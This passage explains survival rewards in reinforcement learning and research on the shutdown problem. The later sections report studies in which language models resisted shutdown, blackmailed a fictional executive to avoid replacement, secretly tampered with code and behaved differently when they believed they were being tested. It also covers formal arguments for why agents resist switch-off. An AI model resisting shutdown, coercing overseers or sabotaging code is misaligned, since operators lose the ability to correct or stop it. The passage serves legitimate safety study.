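Engineers often charge a point per step to make a robot hurry, and this creates the opposite problem. Driving off the dock at step 2 scores −2, which is better than the −10 for completing the task. The designer could fix this case by making the parcel worth more than 18 points instead of 10, or by adding a penalty of more than 8 points for driving off the dock. Either number depends on the distances to the door and the dock, so it may be wrong in another warehouse. (The general result on reward sign and death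 belongs to the question of whether "survive" names one quantity.)

Both problems arise because the steps after the end of an episode count as zero. If the designer kept adding the step reward until step 100 however the episode ended, it would add the same total to every outcome, and the original ranking would return. But the +1 would then no longer help the robot learn to stay alive, because it helps by giving longer episodes a higher total, which is also how it changes the task.

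### Hidden bonuses in imitation learning

The warehouse designer chose to add a bonus, but in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert, the reward can include one that nobody chose. A common method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The discriminator's output, D, is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert. The agent earns more reward when D is high, so it learns to take actions that the discriminator can't tell from the expert's.

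The designer still has to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. Three common ones give these values:

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas increase with D, so they encourage imitation. But the first is never negative, so it has a built-in alive bonus, while the second is never positive and so acts as a penalty on each step. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the resulting faults survival bias, an unintended preference for prolonging episodes, and termination bias, an unintended preference for ending them. The Hopper experiment used the first formula with an untrained discriminator that always gave D = 0.5, so the agent received a constant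 reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues use a small example to show how survival bias can make imitation fail. The example has two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again before going to the goal. Stepping back earns about zero, because the expert never does it, but the agent then earns the reward for moving from 1 to 2 a second time.

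Call that reward a, and call the reward for the final step b. The expert's path returns a + γb, and the detour returns a + γ²a + γ³b. The expert's path is better only if

a < b(1 − γ²)/γ.

With γ = 0.99, the expert's path would earn more only if a were less than about 2 percent of b. If the agent takes the detour, an ideal discriminator outputs D = 1/2 for the first move and D = 2/3 for the last, which makes a about 63 percent of b. The detour therefore earns more even with an ideal discriminator. At this ratio, the expert's path would earn more only with a discount factor below about 0.73, far lower than designers normally use.

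An agent can earn even more by never finishing. Jena and colleagues consider an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R for each expert action and zero for any other. An agent one step from the goal earns R by finishing. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and an expert action, it earns γR + γ³R + …, which adds up to γR/(1 − γ²). This is more than R whenever γ exceeds about 0.618, and about 50 times R when γ = 0.99.

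The fault also appears in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a robot arm at a table with three blocks. In one task the arm had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and in a second it had to push one block next to another. People recorded demonstrations by controlling the arm in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward, the agent completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations. A designer who saw only this might blame the demonstrations or the discriminator, because the method has no explicit bonus for delay.

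### Two remedies and their limits

In Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), Kostrikov and colleagues let the algorithm learn what the end of an episode is worth. DAC adds a state that the agent enters when an episode ends and can never leave. A death state also has no exit, but this state follows success as well as failure. The discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. If the expert finishes quickly, its recordings reach the final state early, and that state gets a high reward. If the expert is a walker that never falls, an agent that falls enters a state absent from the recordings and receives a low reward.

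The final state strongly affects the return because the agent stays there forever. A reward of r in that state adds γr/(1 − γ) to the return from the last step, or 99r when γ = 0.99. With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

But a single final state doesn't distinguish good endings from bad ones. Jena and colleagues point out that an agent might collect the learned reward for finishing after it has ended the episode in the wrong way. In the warehouse, driving off the dock and delivering the parcel would lead to the same state. They propose the third formula in the table above, log D − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. With this reward, a looping agent loses about as much on each wrong action as it gains on each right one. With their ideal discriminator, looping never earns more than finishing.

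They tested the methods in five small grid worlds. In the first two, an episode ends early only if the agent completes the task, by reaching a goal in an empty room or by using a key to get through a locked door. In the other three, the agent can also end an episode by failing, which happens if it opens the wrong one of four doors, opens a blue door before a red one, or steps into lava on the way to the goal. The table gives the percentage of successful test runs.

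| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant −0.69, no imitation | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

In the row for a constant penalty, an agent that learned nothing from the expert solved the empty room every time, because the only way to stop the penalty was to reach the goal. It never opened the red door before the blue one, because opening the blue door right away ended the episode sooner. A high success rate in the empty room is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned to imitate the expert. A score of 1,000 on Hopper is similarly poor evidence that an agent has learned to hop.

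The neutral reward did best overall, but its lead over the always-negative reward was small in some environments, and each figure comes from only three training runs. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of DAC using a different kind of learning algorithm, so the low scores may partly reflect that change.

Researchers also disagree directly about the neutral formula. Kostrikov and colleagues found that AIRL, an earlier method that uses essentially the same formula, could still produce termination bias. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so almost all rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes quickly. The argument for neutrality assumes an agent that can already follow the expert nearly to the goal. The tests differ too, because the grid worlds all have a task to finish, while Kostrikov and colleagues were concerned with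 walkers that have to stay up. The neutral formula seems a good choice for tasks that can be finished, but the value of an ending still matters, and a designer training a walker would still need to check how often episodes end early.

### Survival as a set of operating limits

A designer can also use a survival signal to keep an agent within limits while it works on something else. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat each breach of a limit as if it carried some chance of death. If c is the total size of the breaches at a step, the probability of continuing is

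α = exp(−λc),

where the constant λ sets how severely breaches count. The algorithm multiplies both the reward at that step and the discount factor by α, so a breach reduces the present reward and everything after it. With λ = 0.2, a breach of size 1 removes 18 percent. Ten such steps in a row would leave only 14 percent of the value of later rewards.

This death exists only in the calculation, and the simulated robot keeps moving after a breach. "Survival" here means staying within the limits, not avoiding physical failure. This lets the algorithm learn from what happens after a breach, which it could not do if the episode ended there.

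A constant bonus has an exact meaning in this method. Imagine that the episode stops at a random time, with a probability of 1 − γ at each step. Let P be the probability that the agent reaches that time without a modelled death, and let J be its expected reward at that time, counted as zero if it has "died". Adding a constant η to every reward gives

J(r + η) = J(r) + ηP.

The bonus therefore sets the weight given to survival, and a designer can raise η until P is high enough. In an ordinary task, an alive bonus also rewards delay, as it did in the warehouse, but that is not a problem here because the designer wants the walking to continue.

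Milosevic and colleagues applied the method to three simulated human bodies with between 18 and 90 muscles. The reward at each time step was 1 minus a measure of muscular effort, so it already contained an alive bonus of 1. They set limits on walking speed, the force of the feet on the ground, the strain on the joints and the share of muscles in use. Without these limits, the best way to save effort would be not to walk. All three bodies learned to walk stably within about 5 to 10 million time steps. Their gaits matched human recordings about as well as those from an earlier method that keeps adjusting the penalty for effort. For the body with 90 muscles, the best match was 62.9 percent after 21 million time steps, compared with 64.6 percent after 90 million for the earlier method.

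They then tested whether the task was interfering with survival. On the body with 22 muscles, one agent improved its policy using the full reward, and an otherwise identical agent used survival alone. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Measure | Survival and low effort | Survival alone |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| Task reward per step | 0.822 | 0.794 |
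| Size of breaches per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| Episode length (maximum 1,000) | 922 | 935 |

Removing effort from the objective did not improve survival. The survival-only agent's episodes were slightly longer, but the difference is within the variation between runs. The agent also used more muscular effort, as one would expect, and exceeded the limits by more on average.

This supports the engineer's view in one respect, because the designer of this walker would gain nothing by making survival the only goal. However, both agents were trained to survive, so the comparison doesn't measure what happens when survival carries no reward. The survival-only agent could in principle have learned the same policy as the other agent and matched its survival, so the small difference probably reflects chance and the limits of training. Milosevic and colleagues present the result as a diagnostic for one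 body and do not claim that either agent reached the highest possible survival.

The method also requires a lot of manual design. Finding limits that gave a human-like gait took an extensive search, and the right values differed between bodies. However, a limit on joint torque has physical units that an engineer can check, unlike an abstract reward weight. The limits discourage breaches but don't prevent them, so they can't replace a safety system that blocks dangerous actions. They are also a poor fit for a resource that accumulates or runs down, such as fuel, because the probability of survival doesn't in general limit total use.

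### Survival statistics without survival

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) uses similar vocabulary for a different aim, which is to train simulated robots to reach a goal. The mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a patient's death. In this method the event is reaching the goal, so "surviving" means not having reached it yet. The hazard is the probability that a robot still on its way will reach the goal at the next step.

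Yoshida's agent tries to raise its probability of surviving, whereas a robot heading for a goal does better when that probability is low. The value that the robot maximises is

Q = −[P(T > 0) + γP(T > 1) + γ²P(T > 2) + …],

where T is the time of arrival. The statistics are useful because many training episodes end before the robot gets there. An episode that stops after 200 steps still provides the information that arrival would have taken longer than 200 steps, and survival analysis has standard ways to use such incomplete records.

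Training a robot only to minimise its time of arrival puts no value on what it does afterwards. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid trained this way lunged at the target and fell when it got there. They therefore changed the goal from reaching the target to staying there for several steps in a row, which favours slowing down and keeping balance. On long locomotion tasks that require stability, the new method outperformed the leading alternative by a factor of two to eight, and on manipulation tasks the two performed about equally well. The humanoid learned to stay on its feet without any reward for continuing to operate, because falling over made it harder to remain at the target.

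## The view that continued operation should carry no reward

The safety case for leaving continued operation out of the reward is that an agent rewarded for operating loses reward when people stop it. People sometimes need to stop a machine because it is doing damage, needs repair or has a better replacement. If the warehouse robot earns an alive bonus of one point per step and an operator switches it off halfway through its 1,000-step day, it loses 500 points. If it could keep out of the operator's reach while losing only 20 points, it would end the day with 480 points more than if it had been switched off, and training would reinforce this behaviour if the robot ever came across it. Resisting shutdown would then be part of the robot's objective, even though the designer only wanted it to charge on time.

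A robot that earns one point per parcel delivered has a reason to avoid being switched off only while it has parcels left to deliver. An alive bonus would give it a reason to avoid being switched off even when the warehouse is empty.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described a broader aim, which they called corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists its four parts. A corrigible agent accepts or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. Removing a survival reward helps mainly with the first part, and the main objection to removing it is that this may not help enough even there.

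### Why almost any goal gives a reason to continue

The objection goes back to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises it as the claim that an efficient system with almost any goal will tend to improve its efficiency, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nobody has to program these tendencies in. A chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on until the game ends, because it can't win while it is off. This extends the instrumental self-preservation of Toda's fungus-eater to machines in general.

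Thorstad finds a gap in the argument that agents with a wide range of goals will probably try to stay on because staying on would help with those goals. An agent can have several goals at once, including respecting what people want, and staying on may help with one and harm another. The gap is wider in the cases that worry people most, in which staying on would cause a catastrophe for humanity. Such a catastrophe would also ruin many of the agent's own goals, so the argument needs the further premise that the agent cares little about human welfare or that its other goals outweigh that concern.

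### The formal results and their conditions

Researchers have tried to make the objection precise with several theorems. Alexander Turner and colleagues published one of the best known in 2021, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes its example environment. An agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. The rooms offer further choices, but an agent that shuts down stays shut down.

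As a simplified example, suppose the rooms contain four places where the agent could stay forever, and the reward for each place and for shutdown is drawn at random from the same distribution. If γ is close to 1, the agent's return depends almost entirely on where it ends up. Shutdown can then be the best choice only if it has the highest of the five rewards, which happens at most one time in five. More places to stay would lower this share.

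The result concerns optimal agents and an average over many possible rewards, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider only reward functions that fit an agent's training. Their agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or move to states it never visited in training. If it has learned a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must carry a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states gives another function that fits the training just as well, and a sufficiently patient agent with this function would not shut down. If there are nine such states,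 every function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so at most one function in ten favours it.

This count supports a prediction only if training is equally likely to produce any function that fits. Thorstad considers that implausible because trained models generalize to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has experienced shutdown requests might similarly comply with a new one.

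Elliott Thornley's theorem of 2024 doesn't depend on random rewards. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. If p is the probability that the button ends up pressed, U is the value of staying on and P is the value of shutting down, the expected value is

V = pP + (1 − p)U = U − p(U − P).

Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver ten more parcels if it stays on and none if it shuts down. Leaving its shutdown button alone gives a 50 percent chance of shutdown and five expected parcels. Interfering with the button cuts the chance to 10 percent and raises the expected number to nine. If the designer gave shutdown a value of 20 parcels, the robot would do best by pressing the button itself. The robot lacks a reason to influence the button only when staying on and shutting down have equal value, and removing a survival reward doesn't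 make those values equal.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and give no weight to tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad's main reply is that the basic version leaves out a person asking the agent to stop, which would give the agent information. If the robot counts a serious accident as a loss of 100 parcels, it should shut down once the request raises its estimate of the chance of an accident above about 9 percent. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a proposal on this idea, in which the agent treats a human attempt to switch it off as evidence that stopping would serve its goal. But a robot whose reward counts only parcels would ignore the accident, so the reply depends on the agent's goal already including the right things.

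### Shutdown resistance in language models

Experiments with large language models provide some evidence on the objection. Some of the models interfered with their own shutdown even though, as far as anyone outside the developers knows, they had earned no explicit reward for staying in operation.

The safety organisation Palisade Research ran the largest of these studies. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Partway through a series of maths problems, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials in the basic version, which included no instruction to allow it.

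Instructing models in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2 percent. Chin, however, reports a rate of about 90 percent for Grok 4 even with a strengthened instruction. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, since Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. An earlier Palisade report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, also found that clearer wording reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but did not always eliminate it.

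Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. A team at Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Thorstad reports that the team eliminated resistance in three leading models by making clear which instruction took priority and explaining how to comply. The models still complied when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, and when the shutdown came after the last problem.

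A drive to survive should have produced some resistance in those last two cases. But Chin reports that Palisade saw more resistance when models learned that they would never run again. A weak preference for continuing that instructions can override could explain both results, but these tests can't confirm that.

Task pursuit explains most of the evidence, and Palisade's researchers favour this explanation. It also fits their suggestion, which Chin describes, that reinforcement learning on maths and coding may have taught models to work around obstacles, because it mainly rewards the correct final answer. This supports Omohundro's objection, which doesn't assume a desire to live. A model that stays on to finish its maths problems has the same kind of reason as the chess program. The DeepMind result shows that a clear instruction can override this reason in a short test with an unimportant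 task, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that has been pursuing a demanding goal for weeks.

A study by the AI company Anthropic tested sixteen models in a harsher conflict. Each model worked in a simulated company and read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and several models tried to blackmail the executive. According to Chin, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI had reduced the blackmail rate in its test from 65 to 19 percent, and that newer Claude models were at or near zero. Anthropic's researchers also found other harmful behaviour in related tests, including secret tampering with code, so the training had reduced one harmful response without making the models reliable in other conflicts. Anthropic had not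 seen the blackmail in real use, and Chin notes that models behaved differently when they believed they were being tested.

A newer method could help separate the explanations. *ShutdownMod* (2026) takes a recorded conversation in which an agent works on a task and inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for proof that the request comes from its trusted operator. Asking for proof shouldn't count as resistance if the agent then stops. Varying the timing of the request is useful because pressure from an unfinished task should fade as the task nears its end, while a general drive to continue should not. However, the timing measures only how far the conversation has progressed, and most of the task may remain even after a long conversation.

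### Learning that ignores interruptions

One remedy is to stop the agent from learning that interruptions reduce its reward. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2016 and called it safe interruptibility. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), the key is to treat an intervention as internal to the agent instead of as something the environment does to it. For example, when an operator halts a robot, the algorithm records that the robot took the action "wait".

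Whether this works depends on how the algorithm values the next step. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate for an action towards

r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a),

where s′ is the next state and Q(s′, a) is the estimated return from taking action a there. It assumes that the robot will take the best available action next, even if an operator is about to make it wait. Sarsa, the kind of algorithm Yoshida used, updates towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually follows. It therefore counts the forced waits.

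Suppose a short aisle takes ten steps and a long one takes 14, but on half the days an operator halts the robot in the short aisle for 20 steps. The short aisle then takes 20 steps on average. With Sarsa, the robot learns to take the long aisle, away from the operator. With Q-learning, it still values the short aisle as a ten-step route and keeps using it. The operator can still interrupt it easily, but its deliveries take six steps longer on average than they would by the long aisle.

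Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe a 2017 test by Jan Leike and colleagues that supports this idea in a small gridworld. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, as Orseau and Armstrong's work predicted, while A2C, which learns from the actions it takes, learned to resist it.

The mechanism works best for pauses. If a shutdown ends the episode, Q-learning has no next step to value, so it learns that the later reward is gone. The mechanism also gives little protection against an agent that can use a model of the world to predict a shutdown and plan to prevent it.

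### Rewards that are neutral about length

Thornley and colleagues propose training an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. The agent should choose at random between a short run and a long one, and then do as well as it can within that length.

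Their reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent repeats the same task several times and can't remember its earlier attempts. In attempt i, collecting a coin of value c earns

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the highest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same. There are k possible lengths, a is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The power of λ lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen more often than average and raises it for one it has chosen less often.

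For example, suppose there are two lengths, 32 attempts and λ = 0.9, and the agent always collects as much as possible at the length it chooses. If it chooses the longer length every time, it earns about 15.9 points. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it earns about 32.7 on average. Alternating would earn slightly more, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't know what it did before. Thornley and colleagues prove that, with more than one attempt, every policy with the highest expected return chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

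In their main gridworld, a run lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Simple agents trained with DReST learned to vary the length of their runs and still collect coins effectively. Thornley and colleagues didn't want the agents to favour short runs either, because an advanced agent that preferred an early end might misbehave on purpose to bring about its own shutdown. (Agents can also come to seek death when all their other rewards are negative.)

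Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to new environments. They trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 others. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value an agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. PPO and A2C are standard learning algorithms.

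| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward for coins | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, reward for coins | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful on the new grids, although the agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice reduced overfitting, where an agent learns details that apply only to its training examples.

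An agent that chooses at random between a long and a short run might still resist shutdown, because in the real world it usually affects only the probability of shutdown. The proposal aims for an agent that won't give up any of its score to change that probability. Suppose a robot has an equal chance of a short run worth 10 points and a long run worth 30. By distracting its operator, it could raise the chance of a long run to 90 percent, but the effort would reduce the two scores to 8 and 28. Its expected score would still rise from 20 to 26. A neutral agent ignores the change in probabilities and compares 10 + 30 with 8 + 28, so it leaves the operator alone. Thornley has proved that random choice between lengths leads to this behaviour if the agent also meets certain other conditions. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained agents meet them.

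The latest results appear in a longer write-up on the forum LessWrong, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. It reports training two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with DReST and then testing them on 500 written choices of this kind. The training examples offered only guaranteed outcomes, so there were no probabilities to influence.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
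|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is the strongest evidence for the method so far, because the models applied the training to a kind of choice they had not practised. But the remaining probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23 are high for a safety measure. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions with stated scores, which is far simpler than using tools to complete a long task. The claim that DReST would keep a more advanced agent from resisting shutdown still rests mostly on theory. A neutral agent might also start other programs to carry on its work, as acknowledged in a reply posted with the write-up, although exact copies of the agent would be neutral too.

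### Existential Indifference and episodic rewards

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, wants agents to place no value on their own continuation. Take two states of the world, s and s′, that differ only in whether the agent is operating. The agent is existentially indifferent if

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

for every such pair. U is the value the agent gives to a state, and G measures how well that state achieves its final goal. An alive bonus breaks this rule because it adds to U and not to G. A reward of one point per parcel satisfies it if delivering parcels is the goal.

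The parcel robot can therefore be existentially indifferent and still have a strong reason to avoid the switch. Mao accepts this in an example about a system whose goal is to preserve human knowledge. The system helps a better successor replace it but may resist a shutdown it judges unjustified.

Mao's design adds episodic rewards to deal with part of this problem. The agent receives no reward in one episode for ensuring that it is present in the next. If each episode lasts one day, the robot gains nothing by preventing its owner from scrapping it overnight, but if it were scrapped at noon, it would still lose the reward for half a day's parcels. Shorter episodes would reduce the incentive to prevent this, but they would also reduce the reward for work whose benefits come later.

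Mao would cover the rest by rewarding the agent for supporting its successors and making shutdown easier. Thornley's theorem suggests that this reward is hard to set correctly, because the agent still has a reason to resist shutdown if the reward is too small and has a reason to seek it if the reward is too large. Mao also proposes forbidding the agent from using its own existence as a variable in planning. But a capable agent might reach the same plan by reasoning about "task continuity" instead, which Mao leaves as an open problem.

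Mao's experiments measured language by scoring 600 texts from six model variants for features such as references to the writer's own future. Training on 500 synthetic examples shifted the scores in the intended direction. Mao did not test whether this training reduces resistance to shutdown, so the case for episodic rewards has not been tested directly. Mao also warns that a model could express calm about its end while still preferring to continue.

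### The cost of indifference

An agent that is indifferent to continuing may give up too easily when its task requires it to keep running. In the example grid used by Cullen and colleagues, a short run gives access to a coin worth 2 and a long run to a coin worth 4. An agent with the ordinary reward collects 4 every time, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit. Both agents would get a perfect score for usefulness, because each run is compared only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They expect neutral agents to be useful in the ordinary sense when outcomes are uncertain, and plan to test this.

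One result on language models suggests that training for neutrality can make a model perform worse. In some control questions, delaying shutdown improved the score for every possible run length, so even a neutral agent should have chosen it. After DReST training, Qwen favoured the delay, but Llama had become reluctant to choose it. Llama seems to have learned a simpler rule than neutrality, which is to avoid influencing shutdown in general, even when doing so lowers its score.

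The effect of neutrality on the warehouse robot's deliveries depends on what counts as the end of a run. If a flat battery counts, a neutral robot has no preference between letting its battery run down after six parcels and recharging to deliver 209. If it chose at random, it would average about 108 parcels a day. This would be a serious handicap for any agent that had to earn its own running costs.

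The designer could instead count the run as lasting until the operator presses the switch or the day ends. A robot with a flat battery would then still be on its run but delivering nothing, so it would have a reason to charge. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from disconnecting the charger, including an operator trying to shut it down.

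## Whether "survive" names one quantity to maximise

An instruction to survive doesn't give a designer a single quantity to maximise, even though a robot is always either running or not. Chance usually affects when a robot stops, so the designer has to compare the spreads of possible lifetimes that different policies produce. There are at least four sensible ways to do this, and they can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

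### Four readings of "survive"

Suppose the warehouse robot has ten units of charge left and is too far from its charger to reach it. Under the steady policy, it stands still and stays on for exactly ten more steps. Under the gamble, it connects itself to an old battery pack. Half the time the pack short-circuits and the robot stops after one step, and half the time the robot stays on for 30 steps.

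The most obvious way to compare the two policies is by expected lifetime, the average number of steps before death. This is 10 for the steady policy and 15.5 for the gamble.

The designer could instead compare each policy's chance of lasting until a set time, such as when a mechanic arrives. If the mechanic comes after 10 steps, the steady policy is better, because it always lasts that long and the gamble does so only half the time. If the mechanic comes after 20 steps, the gamble is better, because it still succeeds half the time and the steady policy always fails. Neither policy lasts 40 steps, so comparing them at that point leaves the choice open.

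Discounted alive time is the return from an alive bonus of one point per step. For a lifetime of T steps it equals

(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

| Reading | Steady policy | Gamble | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lifetime | 10 | 15.5 | Gamble |
| Chance of lasting 10 steps | 100% | 50% | Steady |
| Chance of lasting 20 steps | 0% | 50% | Gamble |
| Discounted alive time, γ = 0.9 | 6.51 | 5.29 | Steady |
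| Discounted alive time, γ = 0.99 | 9.56 | 13.51 | Gamble |

The two policies tie at a discount factor of about 0.94.

Each of these three readings is a weighted sum of the robot's chances of still running at each step. Expected lifetime gives every step the same weight, a set horizon puts all the weight on one step, and discounting gives the steps weights of 1, γ, γ² and so on. If one policy gives the robot at least as good a chance of still running at every step as another, it ranks at least as high under all three. For example, charging on time is better than never charging under all of them. The readings can disagree only when one policy is safer early and the other is safer later, as happens here after step ten.

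Choosing a discount factor also sets how far ahead survival matters, even when the designer chooses it to make learning stable. As in the method of Milosevic and colleagues, the discount factor acts as a random deadline. Multiplying the discounted alive time by 1 − γ gives the chance of surviving until that deadline. With γ = 0.9, the deadline comes after about ten steps on average, and the robot survives until the deadline 65 percent of the time under the steady policy and 53 percent under the gamble. With γ = 0.99, the average deadline is about 100 steps.

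The fourth reading is expected log-survival, the average total of Yoshida's reward. Its value for the gamble depends on how the designer describes the battery pack, even though the robot's chance of lasting 20 steps is 50 percent either way. If the state includes whether the pack is faulty, half the trajectories contain a step with no chance of survival. The reward at that step is log 0, or minus infinity, so the average is also minus infinity. If the state leaves out the pack's condition, every trajectory contains the same step with a 50 percent chance of survival, and the total over 20 steps is log 0.5, or −0.69.

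Yoshida rules out infinite penalties by giving every state some chance of survival, but the reward still depends on where the designer places the uncertainty. He also judges the trained agent by its median lifetime, which is another way to compare policies.

### Policies that may never die

Expected lifetime also can't rank two policies when both values are infinite. Suppose one policy gives a robot a 99 percent chance of running forever, another gives it a 1 percent chance, and in all other cases the robot stops after one step. Both expected lifetimes are infinite, although anyone who wanted the robot to survive would choose the first policy. Discounted alive time with γ = 0.99 does rank them, giving the first policy about 99 points and the second about 2.

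An expected lifetime can be infinite even if the robot is certain to die. Suppose the hazard is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The chance of surviving n steps is then 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero, but the expected lifetime is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. No real robot lasts forever, but a simulation that leaves out wear and accidents may give zero hazard to any robot that charges on time. Every sensible policy then has an infinite expected lifetime.

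Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) study a similar problem in planning in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. An agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost but may enter a dead end, a state from which it can't reach the goal. If every policy risks a dead end and dead ends have infinite cost, every policy has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank them. Their example is an expedition to the top of Mount Everest, where every route carries some risk of death and a climber may assign infinite cost to dying. They propose comparing policies first by the probability of reaching the goal, then breaking ties by the expected cost of the successful attempts.

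For survival, policies can be compared first by their probability of never dying. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies how to turn requirements such as "never enter an unsafe state" into rewards. A suitable reward for survival gives one point for every step before death and nothing afterwards, averaged over an endless run. The average is 1 if the robot never dies and 0 if it ever dies, so its expected value is the probability of never dying.

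Discounted rewards can't do this reliably. Alur and colleagues prove that in some problems no discounted reward gives the right answer for every possible set of transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the agent's whole history. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance of stopping after its first step and otherwise runs forever. With γ = 0.99, its discounted alive time is 99.0. A robot with a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping at every step scores 99.9, although it is certain to stop eventually. A higher discount factor would put this pair in the right order, but a smaller chance of stopping at each step would reverse the order again.

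The probability of never dying is zero for every policy that eventually ends in death, so it can't distinguish a robot that lasts a day from one that lasts ten years. It is also very hard to learn. Raising a robot's chance of dying at each step from zero to a constant one in a million reduces its probability of running forever from 100 percent to zero. Detecting a risk that small may take millions of steps, and a smaller one would take longer.

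This is why learning algorithms can't offer their usual guarantee here, a limit on how many times they will produce a policy clearly worse than the best one. The limit depends on the size of the problem and the accuracy required, but not on the unknown probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer such a limit for safety requirements in general. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) extends the negative result, for a related guarantee, to every requirement that can be written in a standard logical language and that no fixed number of steps can settle. A requirement to survive the next 1,000 steps is not affected, because 1,000 steps settle it.

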